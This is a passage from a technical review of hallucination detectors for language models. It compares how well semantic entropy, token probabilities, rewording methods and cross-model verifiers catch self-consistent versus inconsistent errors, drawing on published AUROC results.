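| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
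| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues describe the number of self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, as stable or slightly rising with model size. But on TriviaQA the number rises steeply up to 7 or 8 billion parameters, then levels off or falls a little. Between Qwen2.5 14B and 72B it hardly changes, while inconsistent errors, which a consistency score could have caught, fall by 36%.

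The number of self-consistent errors for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA is uncertain because the paper gives 6,531 in one place and 4,638 in another. The lower number would make the share about 14%, but the upward trend holds with either.

The counts also depend on the sampling temperature and the number of samples. A model repeats itself more often at temperature 0.5 than at 1.0, so a higher temperature would have given lower counts. The count of self-consistent errors dropped steeply as Tan and colleagues added samples, then levelled off after about ten.

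Some of these errors look like common misconceptions. One model repeatedly named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, a claim that also appears on blogs, but the correct answer is magnesium. A model also confused a full moon with a new moon. Larger models may memorise more such false claims while smaller ones guess. Tan and colleagues did not test this, and they say that determining the causes would require the full training data.

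### How detectors do on each kind of error

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. For each model and dataset, they built one test set whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors were all inconsistent, with the same number of errors in both. The table shows the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

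| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 36–54 | 82–92 |
| Average token probability | 46–63 | 65–86 |
| P(True) | 53–75 | 67–85 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 75–86 | 86–96 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained methods on inconsistent errors and usually the worst on self-consistent errors, which the model repeats. Even the classifier, which uses the model's internal states, did worse on self-consistent errors.

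Semantic entropy's AUROC can fall below 50 because some correct answers vary between samples. If every self-consistent error gets the lowest possible score, it ties with the unanimous correct answers and scores below the rest. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is half the percentage of correct answers that are unanimous. For example, if 90% are unanimous, the AUROC is 45. Real results can be slightly above 50 if a few of the self-consistent errors vary in the detector's own samples.

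Reversing the score would not help, because it would raise the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 45 to 55 but lower it on inconsistent errors from 91 to 9.

### Models of the same size also differ

Darshan and colleagues studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size cannot explain much of the difference between them. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B generate text one token at a time. LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps.

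When all three sampled answers to a question were wrong, the researchers called the error "Ghost" if at least two matched and "Flickering" if all three differed. Ghost errors correspond roughly to self-consistent errors, but the rule is much looser than requiring 16 matching answers. A model that picks at random among ten equally likely wrong answers would give at least two matching answers 28% of the time.

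In the main analysis, two answers matched if they shared enough words. A second count used a stricter test that required each answer to entail the other. The ranges below cover TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA.

| Model | Self-consistent share, word overlap | Self-consistent share, entailment |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 7–20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
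| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |

With word overlap, the share of self-consistent errors ranges from 16% to 77%. Dream has the lowest share on every dataset under both tests, but the ranking of the other models varies. On PopQA, for example, LLaDA has the highest share with word overlap and the third highest with entailment.

Shares from different studies are therefore comparable only if the definitions match. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the share is 21% in Tan and colleagues' data and 66.5% in Darshan and colleagues' main analysis. Studies that report such a share should always give the number of samples, the temperature and the rule for agreement.

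Whether an error is self-consistent depends on the model as well as the question. Of the 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, 181 produced self-consistent errors from LLaDA but inconsistent ones from Dream. The reverse happened only 17 times. When asked for Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Darshan and colleagues don't know why some errors are so stable. They tested on PopQA whether the popularity of a question's subject could explain it and found no support for the idea.

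#### The circularity problem

The disagreement score had an AUROC of 34 to 55 on self-consistent errors and 80 to 96 on inconsistent ones. Darshan and colleagues warn that this comparison is partly circular. They sorted the errors by how much the samples agreed and then scored them by how much the samples disagreed, so the self-consistent errors were bound to get low scores. The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.94 to −1.00. Much the same objection applies to Tan and colleagues' results for semantic entropy.

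Despite the circularity, the failure is real for someone using the detector, because the score misses these errors. But the circularity makes the gap poor evidence that repeated errors are harder to detect by other means. To test this, Darshan and colleagues kept the sorting fixed and scored the full responses by the words they shared and, separately, by the distance between their embeddings. Inconsistent errors were still easier to detect for all four models on all three datasets, but the gap shrank from 35–46 points to 13–29 with shared words and 8–26 with embeddings.

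These scores still came from the same samples used to sort the errors. For LLaDA, the researchers therefore drew 18 samples for each of 50 questions per dataset, sorted the errors using nine and scored the other nine. With shared words, the gap was 31 points on TriviaQA, 14 on HotpotQA and 7 on PopQA. With embeddings, it was 29, 8 and only 2.

Another detector was trained on how LLaDA and Dream fill in a single answer, without comparing samples. It reached an AUROC of 60 to 79 on self-consistent errors, which shows that these errors can leave a trace inside the model that a black-box detector cannot access.

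### Overall AUROC is a weighted average

AUROC compares a random hallucination with a random correct answer. If a share s of the hallucinations are self-consistent, the random hallucination is self-consistent with probability s, so:

overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on self-consistent errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on inconsistent errors)

This is exact as long as all the AUROCs use the same correct answers. In the running example of 1,000 answers, 120 of the 200 hallucinations were unanimous, so s is 60%. The consistency score has an AUROC of 45 on those 120 and 96.5 on the other 80, and 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 96.5 gives the 65.6 calculated earlier.

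The published results for LLaDA on TriviaQA fit as well. The self-consistent share was 77.4%, and the AUROCs on the two kinds of error were 50.6 and 96.3:

0.774 × 50.6 + 0.226 × 96.3 = 60.9

Darshan and colleagues report 60.9. The formula also reproduces their figures for HotpotQA and PopQA.

A detector's AUROC can therefore fall substantially even if it detects each kind of error as well as before. In Tan and colleagues' results, typical AUROCs are 45 for self-consistent errors and 91 for inconsistent ones. With those values, the overall AUROC falls from 77 to 63 if the self-consistent share of errors rises from 30% to 60%.

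With the same two values and the TriviaQA shares in the first table, the projected AUROC falls from 88 for Qwen2.5 3B to 78 for the 72B model, and from 89 for the smallest Llama to 76 for the largest. These are projections because Tan and colleagues measured AUROC only for models between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The real fall could be smaller if larger models also give more stable correct answers, which would make both kinds of error easier to distinguish from correct answers.

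The formula also gives an upper limit on the overall AUROC. If self-consistent errors always get the lowest score, their AUROC is at most 50, and the AUROC on the other errors is at most 100. The overall AUROC is then at most 100 − 50s, which is 85.5 when s is 29% and 70 when s is 60%.

### The separate effect of a lower error rate

A larger model usually hallucinates less often, which raises the detector's FDR even if its ROC curve stays the same. A builder who sees only the higher FDR could wrongly conclude that the detector has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

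The next table uses an invented case to separate the two effects. The detector flags every answer whose samples disagree. These include all inconsistent errors and 10% of correct answers. Its AUROC on each kind of error is the same as in the running example.

| Case | Base rate | Self-consistent share | AUROC | Detection rate | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 20% | 86 | 80% | 11% |
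| Only the base rate changes | 20% | 20% | 86 | 80% | 33% |
| Only the mix of errors changes | 50% | 60% | 66 | 40% | 20% |
| Both change | 20% | 60% | 66 | 40% | 50% |

A builder can respond to a lower base rate of hallucinations by using a stricter threshold and accepting fewer flags. But if the mix of errors has changed, no threshold will recover the lost detections, and the detector needs another kind of signal.

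The detector looks much worse on the large model in the last row, but only about 14% of that model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 18% for the small model.

### Small models and unstable correct answers

A detector could also fail on a small model because the model answers many questions correctly in only some samples. If the model answers a question correctly in 70% of samples, five samples will all be correct only 17% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that is correct in 95% of samples.

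Unstable correct answers lower the AUROC on both kinds of error. If the share of correct answers that are unanimous falls from 90% to 60%, the AUROC on self-consistent errors drops from 45 to 30. The steep early part of the ROC curve also becomes flatter, because disagreement is weaker evidence of an error.

There is little direct evidence for this. It would require measuring how often correct answers vary at each model size, which no published study seems to have done. Some results for small models suggest that size alone does not make a detector fail. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

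| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.4 | 73.7 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.2 | 77.7 | 70.1 |

The results on TriviaQA are as good as many of those for larger models. For Llama and Qwen, AUROC fell along with accuracy. Llama answered 64% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, 48% on BioASQ and 22% on MedicalQA. Unstable correct answers would produce this pattern, but so would an entailment model that has trouble comparing medical terms.

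*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tests four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models with 200 TriviaQA questions each. On Llama 3.2 3B, a simple word-overlap score came first at 83.6, and semantic entropy scored 69.1. On Qwen2.5 3B, semantic entropy came first at 89.2. These results can't establish a ranking or show that a detector works on one small model and fails on another, because Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only five. The 95% interval for semantic entropy on Llama runs from 49.9 to 85.9.

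Llama 3.2 3B answered 64% of TriviaQA questions correctly in one study and 6% in the other. The prompts, the grading or the compressed versions of the models in *Does the Ranking Hold?* may explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a builder cannot infer a base rate from a model's name and size.

A small model can also expose a flaw in how a detector uses entropy. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims by sorting 25 new samples into those that support the claim, those that contradict it and those that do neither, then computing the entropy over the three groups. If the model is guessing a date and every new sample gives a different one, all 25 may contradict the claim. The entropy is then 0 because all the samples are in one group, and the detector labels the claim safe. Using the share of samples that contradict the claim as the score avoids this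 problem.

### Does detection get harder as models grow?

The best test would run one text-only detector on many sizes of the same model family and report the AUROC and the mix of errors for each. No such study seems to exist. White-box detectors, which use internal states, have had broader tests. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports results for 25 models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, but white-box results can't show how a score based on sampled answers changes with model size.

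The partial evidence is mixed. In the ensemble study by Chauhan and colleagues, black-box scores did slightly better on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini, presumably the smaller model. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports English SelfCheckGPT results of 57.9 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 59.0 for a 24-billion-parameter one, but the standard errors are above 14 points, far too large to reveal a trend.

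#### Three sizes of Phi-3

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) tested its detector, ConFactCheck, on three sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3. ConFactCheck turns each key fact in an answer, such as a name or number, into a question. The model answers these questions, and a judge checks whether the new answers match the original facts. A further step uses token probabilities to check how confident the model was in the regenerated facts, so the full method is not black-box.

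The researchers measured AUC-PR, whose chance level equals the hallucination rate. Each cell gives the AUC-PR followed by that chance level.

| Dataset | Phi-3 3.8B | Phi-3 7B | Phi-3 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.64 |
| WebQA | 0.63 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.50 |

The three model sizes have similar AUC-PR values but different chance levels, so detection is less similar across them than Gupta and colleagues conclude. On NQ-Open, the smallest model's AUC-PR is only 0.04 above chance, compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for the larger two. On HotpotQA, the margins are 0.05, 0.14 and 0.12. The margins are nearly equal only on WebQA.

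On this reading, the detector worked better on the larger models for two of the three datasets. This contradicts the idea that detection always gets harder as models grow, and would be consistent with small models failing to repeat facts they had given correctly. But the models covered a narrow range, from 3.8 to 13 billion parameters, and the study did not separate self-consistent errors from other errors.

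#### An older study with the opposite result

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, found that hallucinations were harder to detect in larger models. They trained models from scratch on facts stated as subject, relation and object, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. For each model, they trained detectors that started from the model's own weights.

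Larger models trained for longer hallucinated less, but the detectors' AUC-PR was lower for them. Hron and colleagues took this as a sign that the remaining errors were harder to find. The chance level of AUC-PR falls with the hallucination rate, so they were wrong to write in a figure caption that AUC-PR does not depend on the proportion of hallucinations. They acknowledged in their limitations section that differences in hallucination rates strongly affected the detectors. The study described the problem early, but its results can't show how much of the decline came from harder errors and how much from the lower hallucination rate.

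Tests of text-only detectors cover some fairly recent models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. There seem to be no comparable results for the frontier models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the share of errors that are self-consistent has kept rising, or how training a model to reason changes that share.

### When the samples hardly vary

The extreme case is a model that almost always gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Bouchard and Chauhan found this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on two multiple-choice datasets, CSQA and AI2-ARC. On average, 99% and 100% of the 15 samples per question, drawn at temperature 1.0, exactly matched the original answer. The black-box scores did very poorly, and rejecting the answers with the lowest confidence did not make the rest more accurate.

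Token probabilities were still informative for Gemini 1.5 Flash, since a score based on them reached an AUROC of 93 on AI2-ARC. The failure depended on both the model and the task. Rejecting low-confidence answers did raise accuracy for the other three models on these datasets, and for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the other four. A builder should check whether the samples differ at all before blaming a scoring formula.

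### Consistency and correctness

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured consistency differently, by putting the same multiple-choice questions to 16 models with small changes to the prompt, such as a different order of options or examples. They called a model consistent on a question if its answers to two randomly chosen versions of the prompt matched at least 80% of the time.

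Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both answered about 35% of the questions in the medical dataset Med-HALT correctly. But the smaller, newer Llama 3 model was more consistent. Changing the prompt altered its answer at least once on 31% of questions, compared with 61% for the Llama 2 model. Two models can therefore have the same base rate and very different mixes of errors.

The dataset also mattered. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, were consistent, while many more answers on Med-HALT changed with the prompt.

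The researchers then tested whether four detection scores tracked correctness or consistency. For each model, they compared the average score of correct answers with that of wrong ones, and did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. Across the 16 models, the difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was statistically significant (p below 0.05) in 11 of 12 combinations of score and dataset, while the difference between correct and wrong answers was significant in only six.

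Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors find "consistency, not correctness", but their results support the weaker claim that the scores follow consistency more closely than correctness. Their version of SelfCheckGPT separated correct answers from wrong ones on two of the three datasets. On one of those, Wiki-FACTOR, the evidence was stronger for correctness (p = 0.001) than for consistency (p = 0.058). Comparing averages also discards much of the information in the scores, as the researchers acknowledge. Their tests cover only multiple-choice questions, older models and simple detectors.

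### Finding the cause on your own data

When a detector does worse on a new model, its builder can use the weighted average to work out how much of the change comes from a different mix of self-consistent and inconsistent hallucinations. This requires labelled answers from both models, with the hallucinations sorted into the two types by the same rule.

In Darshan and colleagues' TriviaQA results, 30.3% of Dream's errors are self-consistent. The score has an AUROC of 51.1 on those errors and 88.1 on the inconsistent ones, which gives an overall AUROC of 76.9. For LLaDA, 77.4% of errors are self-consistent and the overall AUROC is 60.9, which is 16 points lower. If Dream had LLaDA's share of self-consistent errors but kept its own two AUROCs, its overall AUROC would be 59.5, so the different mix of errors accounts for the whole gap. The score is better at finding LLaDA's inconsistent errors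 than Dream's, with an AUROC of 96.3 against 88.1.

The builder should sort the errors with one set of samples and score them with another, for the reason Darshan and colleagues give. Sorting with only three samples is noisy. When they repeated the sorting with 18, about 21% of the hallucinations changed groups.

The following table lists the most common symptoms. Several causes can act at once, so it is worth running more than one check.

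| Symptom | Likely cause | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| The ROC curve starts steeply, but its long straight line to the top right corner begins lower than on the old model | A larger share of self-consistent errors | Sort the labelled hallucinations by agreement and compute the share and AUROC of each kind |
| The ROC curve is unchanged, but the FDR curve is higher | A lower base rate | Put the new base rate into the FDR formula with the old detection and false alarm rates, and compare the result with the measured FDR |
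| The ROC curve rises slowly from the start, and the FDR is high among the first flags | Correct answers that vary, or a comparison method that treats paraphrases as disagreement | Read the 50 most suspicious correct answers, and measure how many correct answers are unanimous |
| The ROC curve is close to the diagonal, and nearly all answers have the lowest score | Samples that hardly vary | Compute the exact-match rate and confirm that the provider applies the temperature setting |
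| The ROC curve starts with a straight line that ends beyond the false alarm limit | Many answers tied at the highest score | Count the tied answers, then draw more samples or use a graded similarity |
| The ROC curve lies mostly below the diagonal | A reversed score, or errors that are more consistent than the correct answers | Check the sign of the score, then compute the AUROC on inconsistent errors alone |
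| AUC-PR is the same for two models with different base rates | A real difference in detection hidden by the change in chance level | Compare each AUC-PR with its base rate, and compare the AUROCs |

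## Adding reworded questions and other models

Sampling more answers to the same question cannot expose an error that the model repeats every time, because correct answers can be just as consistent. A detector needs evidence that tends to differ between correct and wrong answers, and it can get this from text alone by rewording the question or asking another model.

In the running example of 1,000 answers, 840 are unanimous: 720 right and 120 wrong. Suppose a second model agrees with 90% of these right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If the detector also flags the unanimous answers that the second model contradicts, it catches 96 more hallucinations and raises 72 more false alarms. The detection rate rises from 40% to 88% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 19%. The error rate among accepted answers falls from 14.3% to 3.6%, which meets a 10% target that no threshold could meet before.

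The second model helps only if it agrees with wrong answers less often than with right ones. If it agreed with 90% of each, the extra flags would fall on 72 right answers and 12 wrong ones, the same mix as picking unanimous answers at random.

### Rewording the question

Some repeated errors depend on how the question is worded. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that was asked three times whether 3691 is a prime number. It answered no each time and gave false factors. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the model correctly answered yes.

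Their detector turns this observation into a score.

1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question.
2. It compares each rewording with the original and discards any that mean something different.
3. The target model answers each remaining question once.
4. A language model compares the original question and answer with each new question and answer. It gives 0 if the two pairs mean the same and 1 if they don't.
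5. The detector averages these numbers.

With k rewordings, the score is (1/k) Σⱼ C(original pair, j-th new pair), where C is the 0 or 1 from step 4. The comparison has to include the questions because a rewording can reverse the correct answer. For example, answering "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with answering "no" to "Does 3691 have a factor other than 1 and itself?"

The full version of SAC3 also puts the original question and the rewordings to a verifier model. It adds the results to the first score:

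full score = Q + λ(M + QM)

Q is the score from the target model's answers to the rewordings, M is the score from the verifier's answers to the original question, and QM is the score from the verifier's answers to the rewordings. The weight λ is 1 by default, and a builder can lower it for a less trustworthy verifier.

#### What the results show

The most convincing results come from answers that GPT-3.5 wrote and the researchers labelled by hand, for 250 questions from each of two datasets. The verifiers answered each original question and its rewordings. The table gives AUROC.

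| Method | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples of the original question | 74.2 | 70.5 |
| Rewordings | 81.3 | 77.2 |
| Verifier, Falcon-7B | 83.0 | 67.5 |
| Verifier, Guanaco-33B | 88.0 | 72.7 |
| Rewordings and Guanaco-33B | 87.0 | 77.2 |

Rewording added about seven points on both datasets. With only 250 answers, each figure is uncertain by roughly six points or more, but Zhang and colleagues also found gains of five to eight points for GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The verifiers were less reliable, as Falcon-7B helped on HotpotQA but did worse than ordinary sampling on NQ-open.

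Two other tests gave much higher figures, but these deserve less weight. Rewording raised AUROC from 65.9 to 99.4 on questions about prime numbers and from 56.1 to 99.7 on questions about US senators. The researchers wrote the wrong answers for these tests themselves. The correct answer was always "yes" for the primes and always "no" for the senators, so a detector could have scored 100 by reading that one word. SAC3 doesn't use this shortcut, but the results mainly show that GPT-3.5 usually answered the reworded questions correctly.

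The paper's introduction also lists 97.0 as the AUROC for the senator questions, but the results section gives it as the share of hallucinations caught at a threshold of 0.5. That test had no correct answers, so flagging everything would have scored 100. Adding Guanaco-33B lowered the share to 85.6 because the verifiers refused to answer many of the questions. A refusal neither supports nor contradicts an answer, so a detector should leave it out of the average.

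#### Cost and limits

With the default settings, rewording takes ten answers from the target model, as ordinary sampling does. It also takes one call to write the rewordings, ten to check them and ten to compare the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the gains shrank after about five rewordings and suggested using two to four rewordings.

Rewording can't expose an error that doesn't depend on the wording. A model that has wrongly learned that aluminium is the lightest structural metal will probably give that answer however the question is worded. Rewording can also make a model change a correct answer. This adds false alarms, so the builder has to set a new threshold.

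### Asking the model to answer with doubt

In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) keep the question the same but change the start of the answer. They first ask the question normally at temperature 0, then ask it again with an answer that already begins "I am not sure but it could be", which the model completes. An entailment model compares the two answers, and the score is its raw output for contradiction minus its raw output for entailment. The method needs only one extra answer.

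On about 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA and NQ-open, two such expressions of doubt left 86% to 90% of correct answers unchanged, but only 43% to 48% of wrong ones. For HotpotQA, flagging every changed answer would have given a detection rate of about 55% and a false alarm rate of about 12%.

On larger sets, the method did about as well as the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT with eight samples. Its AUROC was 72.7 against 73.0 on HotpotQA, and 74.1 against 68.1 on NQ-open. Expressing certainty with "It must be" also worked, giving an AUROC of 74.6 on HotpotQA and 72.3 on NQ-open. The benefit therefore seems to come from changing the prompt, not from expressing doubt in particular.

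Nearly half of the wrong answers stayed the same after the change. Joo and colleagues tried to use shifts in the model's token probabilities to separate these from the correct answers that also didn't change, but the AUROC was mostly around 50. They tested only text-davinci-003, an old GPT-3 model that continues whatever text it receives. If a provider doesn't let developers start the model's answer, they would have to put the phrase in the instructions, which may work differently.

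### Comparing answers with a verifier model

A second model has different training and may not share the error. Xue and colleagues found that existing formulas come close to a ceiling on self-consistency. They use a second model, the verifier, to add information that the target model's samples lack. They draw ten answers a₁ to a₁₀ from the target model and ten, b₁ to b₁₀, from the verifier, and fill a ten-by-ten table with the entailment probability between each aⱼ and each bₖ. The cross-model disagreement is 1 minus the average of that table, just as mean pairwise distance is 1 minus the average of the table for the target model alone.

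If the verifier and the entailment model never made mistakes, the average of the cross-model table would equal the share of the target model's samples that are correct. Real verifiers make mistakes, so the average is only a rough guide to correctness.

On the Chris Rea question, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was wrong in nine samples out of ten, but its self-disagreement was only 0.183. The verifier, Mixtral-8x7B, gave the right name all ten times, and the cross-model disagreement was 0.922. If Llama had been right nine times out of ten, the cross-model disagreement would have been about 0.1.

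The simplest way to use both numbers is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × self-disagreement + λ × cross-model disagreement

With λ at 0.5, the wrong answer scores 0.55 and the reversed case about 0.14. The builder chooses λ using labelled answers. With a well-chosen λ, the weighted average came close to the ceiling that Xue and colleagues estimated for the two tables together.

Filling the cross-model table takes 100 entailment checks. If the goal is only to judge the answer the user receives, comparing that answer with the ten verifier samples, as SAC3 does, takes ten checks.

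### Calling the verifier only for middling scores

Asking the verifier about every question doubles the number of samples, so Xue and colleagues propose a two-stage rule with three thresholds, t₁, t* and t₂.

1. Draw ten samples from the target model and compute the self-disagreement.
2. If it is below t₁, accept the answer. If it is above t*, flag the answer.
3. Otherwise, draw ten samples from the verifier and compute the cross-model disagreement. Accept the answer if this is below t₂, and flag it if not.

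The builder decides what share of questions may go to the verifier and uses labelled answers to set the thresholds. If the share is 30%, each question takes an average of 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13 samples instead of 20.

The saving in computation depends on the sizes of the two models. Xue and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a sample is proportional to the model's number of parameters. If the target model has 7 billion parameters and the verifier has 70 billion, ten verifier samples take as much computation as 100 target samples. Compared with sampling the target model alone, the total computation is 11 times as high when every question goes to the verifier and four times as high when 30% do.

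#### How much of the gain survives

The researchers tested 20 pairs of target and verifier models on three datasets, using 400 labelled questions to set the thresholds and another 400 for testing. The next table shows how many questions had to be sent to the verifier, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to achieve a given share of the largest gain in AUROC.

| Dataset | Largest gain | Questions needed for 70% of it | Questions needed for 95% of it |
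|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10 points | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 10 points | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 7 points | 39.5% | 72.0% |

Sending 30% of questions to the verifier would therefore bring less than 70% of the gain on each of the three datasets. Xue and colleagues say the method achieves high performance with very little computation, which seems generous. Keeping 95% of the gain on Natural Questions would still take about 17 samples per question instead of 20.

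#### The errors that skip the second stage

The rule accepts answers with very low self-disagreement without consulting the verifier. These include errors that the model repeats in every sample, where the verifier is most needed. If t₁ were 0.1, the Chris Rea question would reach the verifier because one sample differed, but a question with ten identical wrong answers would not.

A builder can avoid this by setting t₁ to 0, so that every answer below t* goes to the verifier and the detector flags the rest immediately. In the running example, 84% of questions have unanimous samples, so at least that many would go to the verifier. The saving is therefore smallest for models whose samples rarely vary.

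### Pooling samples from several models

With more than two models, a system can treat all of them equally instead of making one the target. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) divide a fixed number of samples evenly among the models and group the answers by meaning. The largest group provides the final answer. The suspicion score is the semantic entropy over all the groups, which they call consortium entropy.

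Suppose four models each give ten answers. Three always give the right answer and one always gives the same wrong answer. The pooled entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.56 nats, and the system returns the right answer. The mistaken model's own answers have an entropy of 0, so an entropy check on that model alone would have missed the error.

The study formed groups from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks, including school mathematics, graduate-level science, eight academic subjects and common misconceptions. Each group produced about 40 samples per question. The study compared each group's AUROC with that of its best model when that model alone produced the same number of samples.

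Each model's capability was measured on a separate set of ten subjects. A team was "strong" if its models averaged at least 70 points out of 100, and "well-matched" if their scores had a standard deviation of at most five points.

| Teams | Number of teams | Share that beat their best member's AUROC | Average change from best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well-matched | 586 | 92% | +1.8% |
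| Strong | 1,580 | 81% | +1.2% |
| Well-matched | 928 | 68% | +0.9% |
| Random | 1,000 | 8% | −4.0% |

The well-matched strong teams beat their best member 92% of the time, but usually by little. A gain of 1.8% would raise an AUROC of 80 to about 81.5. The best member is a demanding comparison, though, because a builder may not know in advance which model is best. Against the median member, the same teams gained 5.6% on average.

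Till and colleagues scored each team on its majority answers and each single model on that model's own answers, so the results don't show how well a team would flag a particular model's errors. Open-ended answers could also give different results, because almost all the answers tested were multiple-choice letters or numbers that a program could match exactly.

#### Why stronger models gain more

Teams of strong models improve most reliably, which is surprising because their best members are harder to beat. Till and colleagues suggest that when a strong model can't answer a question correctly, its wrong answers are less random, so it tends to repeat the same mistake in every sample. The entropy of its own samples then doesn't reveal the mistake, which leaves more errors that can be detected by adding other models. Weak models give more random wrong answers, so the entropy of their own samples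 already reveals many of their errors.

This agrees with the finding that a larger share of big models' errors are self-consistent, but Till and colleagues did not test the explanation directly. They also cite research suggesting that stronger models fail in increasingly similar ways. If that continues, teams of the strongest models could gain less than the teams tested here.

#### Where mixed teams lose

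Weak models in a team often disagree with a correct answer, which raises the entropy of correct answers and makes them look like hallucinations. Mythomax alone had an AUROC of 69.0, but pooling its samples with those of the weaker Command Light lowered this to 66.3.

Even in that team, near-unanimous answers were correct more often than near-unanimous answers from Mythomax alone. Two models rarely make the same mistake in every sample. A mixed team can therefore suit a system that answers only when agreement is almost complete, even if a single model has the better AUROC.

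Pooling models has another weakness on obscure topics, where perhaps only one of them answers correctly. If several others give the same wrong answer, they outvote the correct one. Till and colleagues suggest giving more weight to models that are known to be strong or that are more confident.

### When models share an error

Another model can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same error itself. Tan and colleagues counted how many of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors another model also repeated in all its samples.

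| Other model | TriviaQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4% | 15.9% |

The overlap ranges from 5% to 29%, so most of the repeated errors are specific to one model. Among the largest models, Qwen2.5 72B shares more errors with Qwen2.5-7B than Llama 3.1 70B does, as expected from models with similar training. But at 3 billion parameters, the Llama model shares more errors with Qwen2.5-7B than the Qwen model does.

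These figures understate the problem because they leave out partial overlap. If a verifier gives the same wrong answer in eight samples out of ten, Tan and colleagues don't count the error as shared. Yet with perfect entailment judgements, the cross-model disagreement would be only 0.2, which could easily fall below the threshold.

Some shared errors probably come from training text, since several companies may have trained their models on the same web pages that repeat a misconception. Agreement between two models is then weaker evidence that an answer is correct. If two verifiers each repeat 15% of the target model's errors and their mistakes are independent, both will repeat about 2% of them. But if they learned the same misconceptions, the share could stay near 15% no matter how many verifiers are added. Detecting such an error requires evidence from outside the models, such as a reliable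 document.

### What a weaker verifier can do

A verifier doesn't have to be better than the target model. In the Chris Rea example, Mixtral corrected the generally stronger Llama-3-70B. Xue and colleagues found that verifiers weaker than the target also improved detection. AUROC kept rising as more questions went to a strong verifier, but with a weak one it rose and then fell, because the verifier's answers began to override self-disagreement scores that were more reliable.

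A weak verifier does harm mostly by raising false alarms. Suppose it agrees with only half of the 720 unanimous right answers in the running example and 10% of the 120 wrong ones. It then contradicts 108 hallucinations, more than the 96 that the better verifier found. But it also contradicts 360 correct answers, so 77% of the new flags are false, compared with 43% for the better verifier.

Tan and colleagues also measured the effect of verifier size, using a different kind of detector. They gave the target model's answer to a verifier, trained a classifier on the verifier's hidden states, and combined it with a classifier trained on the target model's own hidden states. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, verifiers with 3 billion parameters raised AUROC by 0.5 to 2 points, while those with 70 or 72 billion raised it by 4 to 8.5 points. The Llama verifier helped more than the Qwen one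 at each size, even at 3 billion parameters, where Llama repeated more of the errors. The share of errors a verifier repeats is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how much it will help.

The combined detector is white-box, but its verifier half needs only the target model's text. A builder with an open verifier model and some labelled answers could use that half alone. It would need one pass through the verifier and no extra samples from either model.

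### Replacing the samples with a small model

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also avoids repeated sampling when a user asks a question. Its method, DisAAD, does the sampling beforehand, while training a small model to imitate the target model, and then measures the small model's uncertainty instead of the target's.

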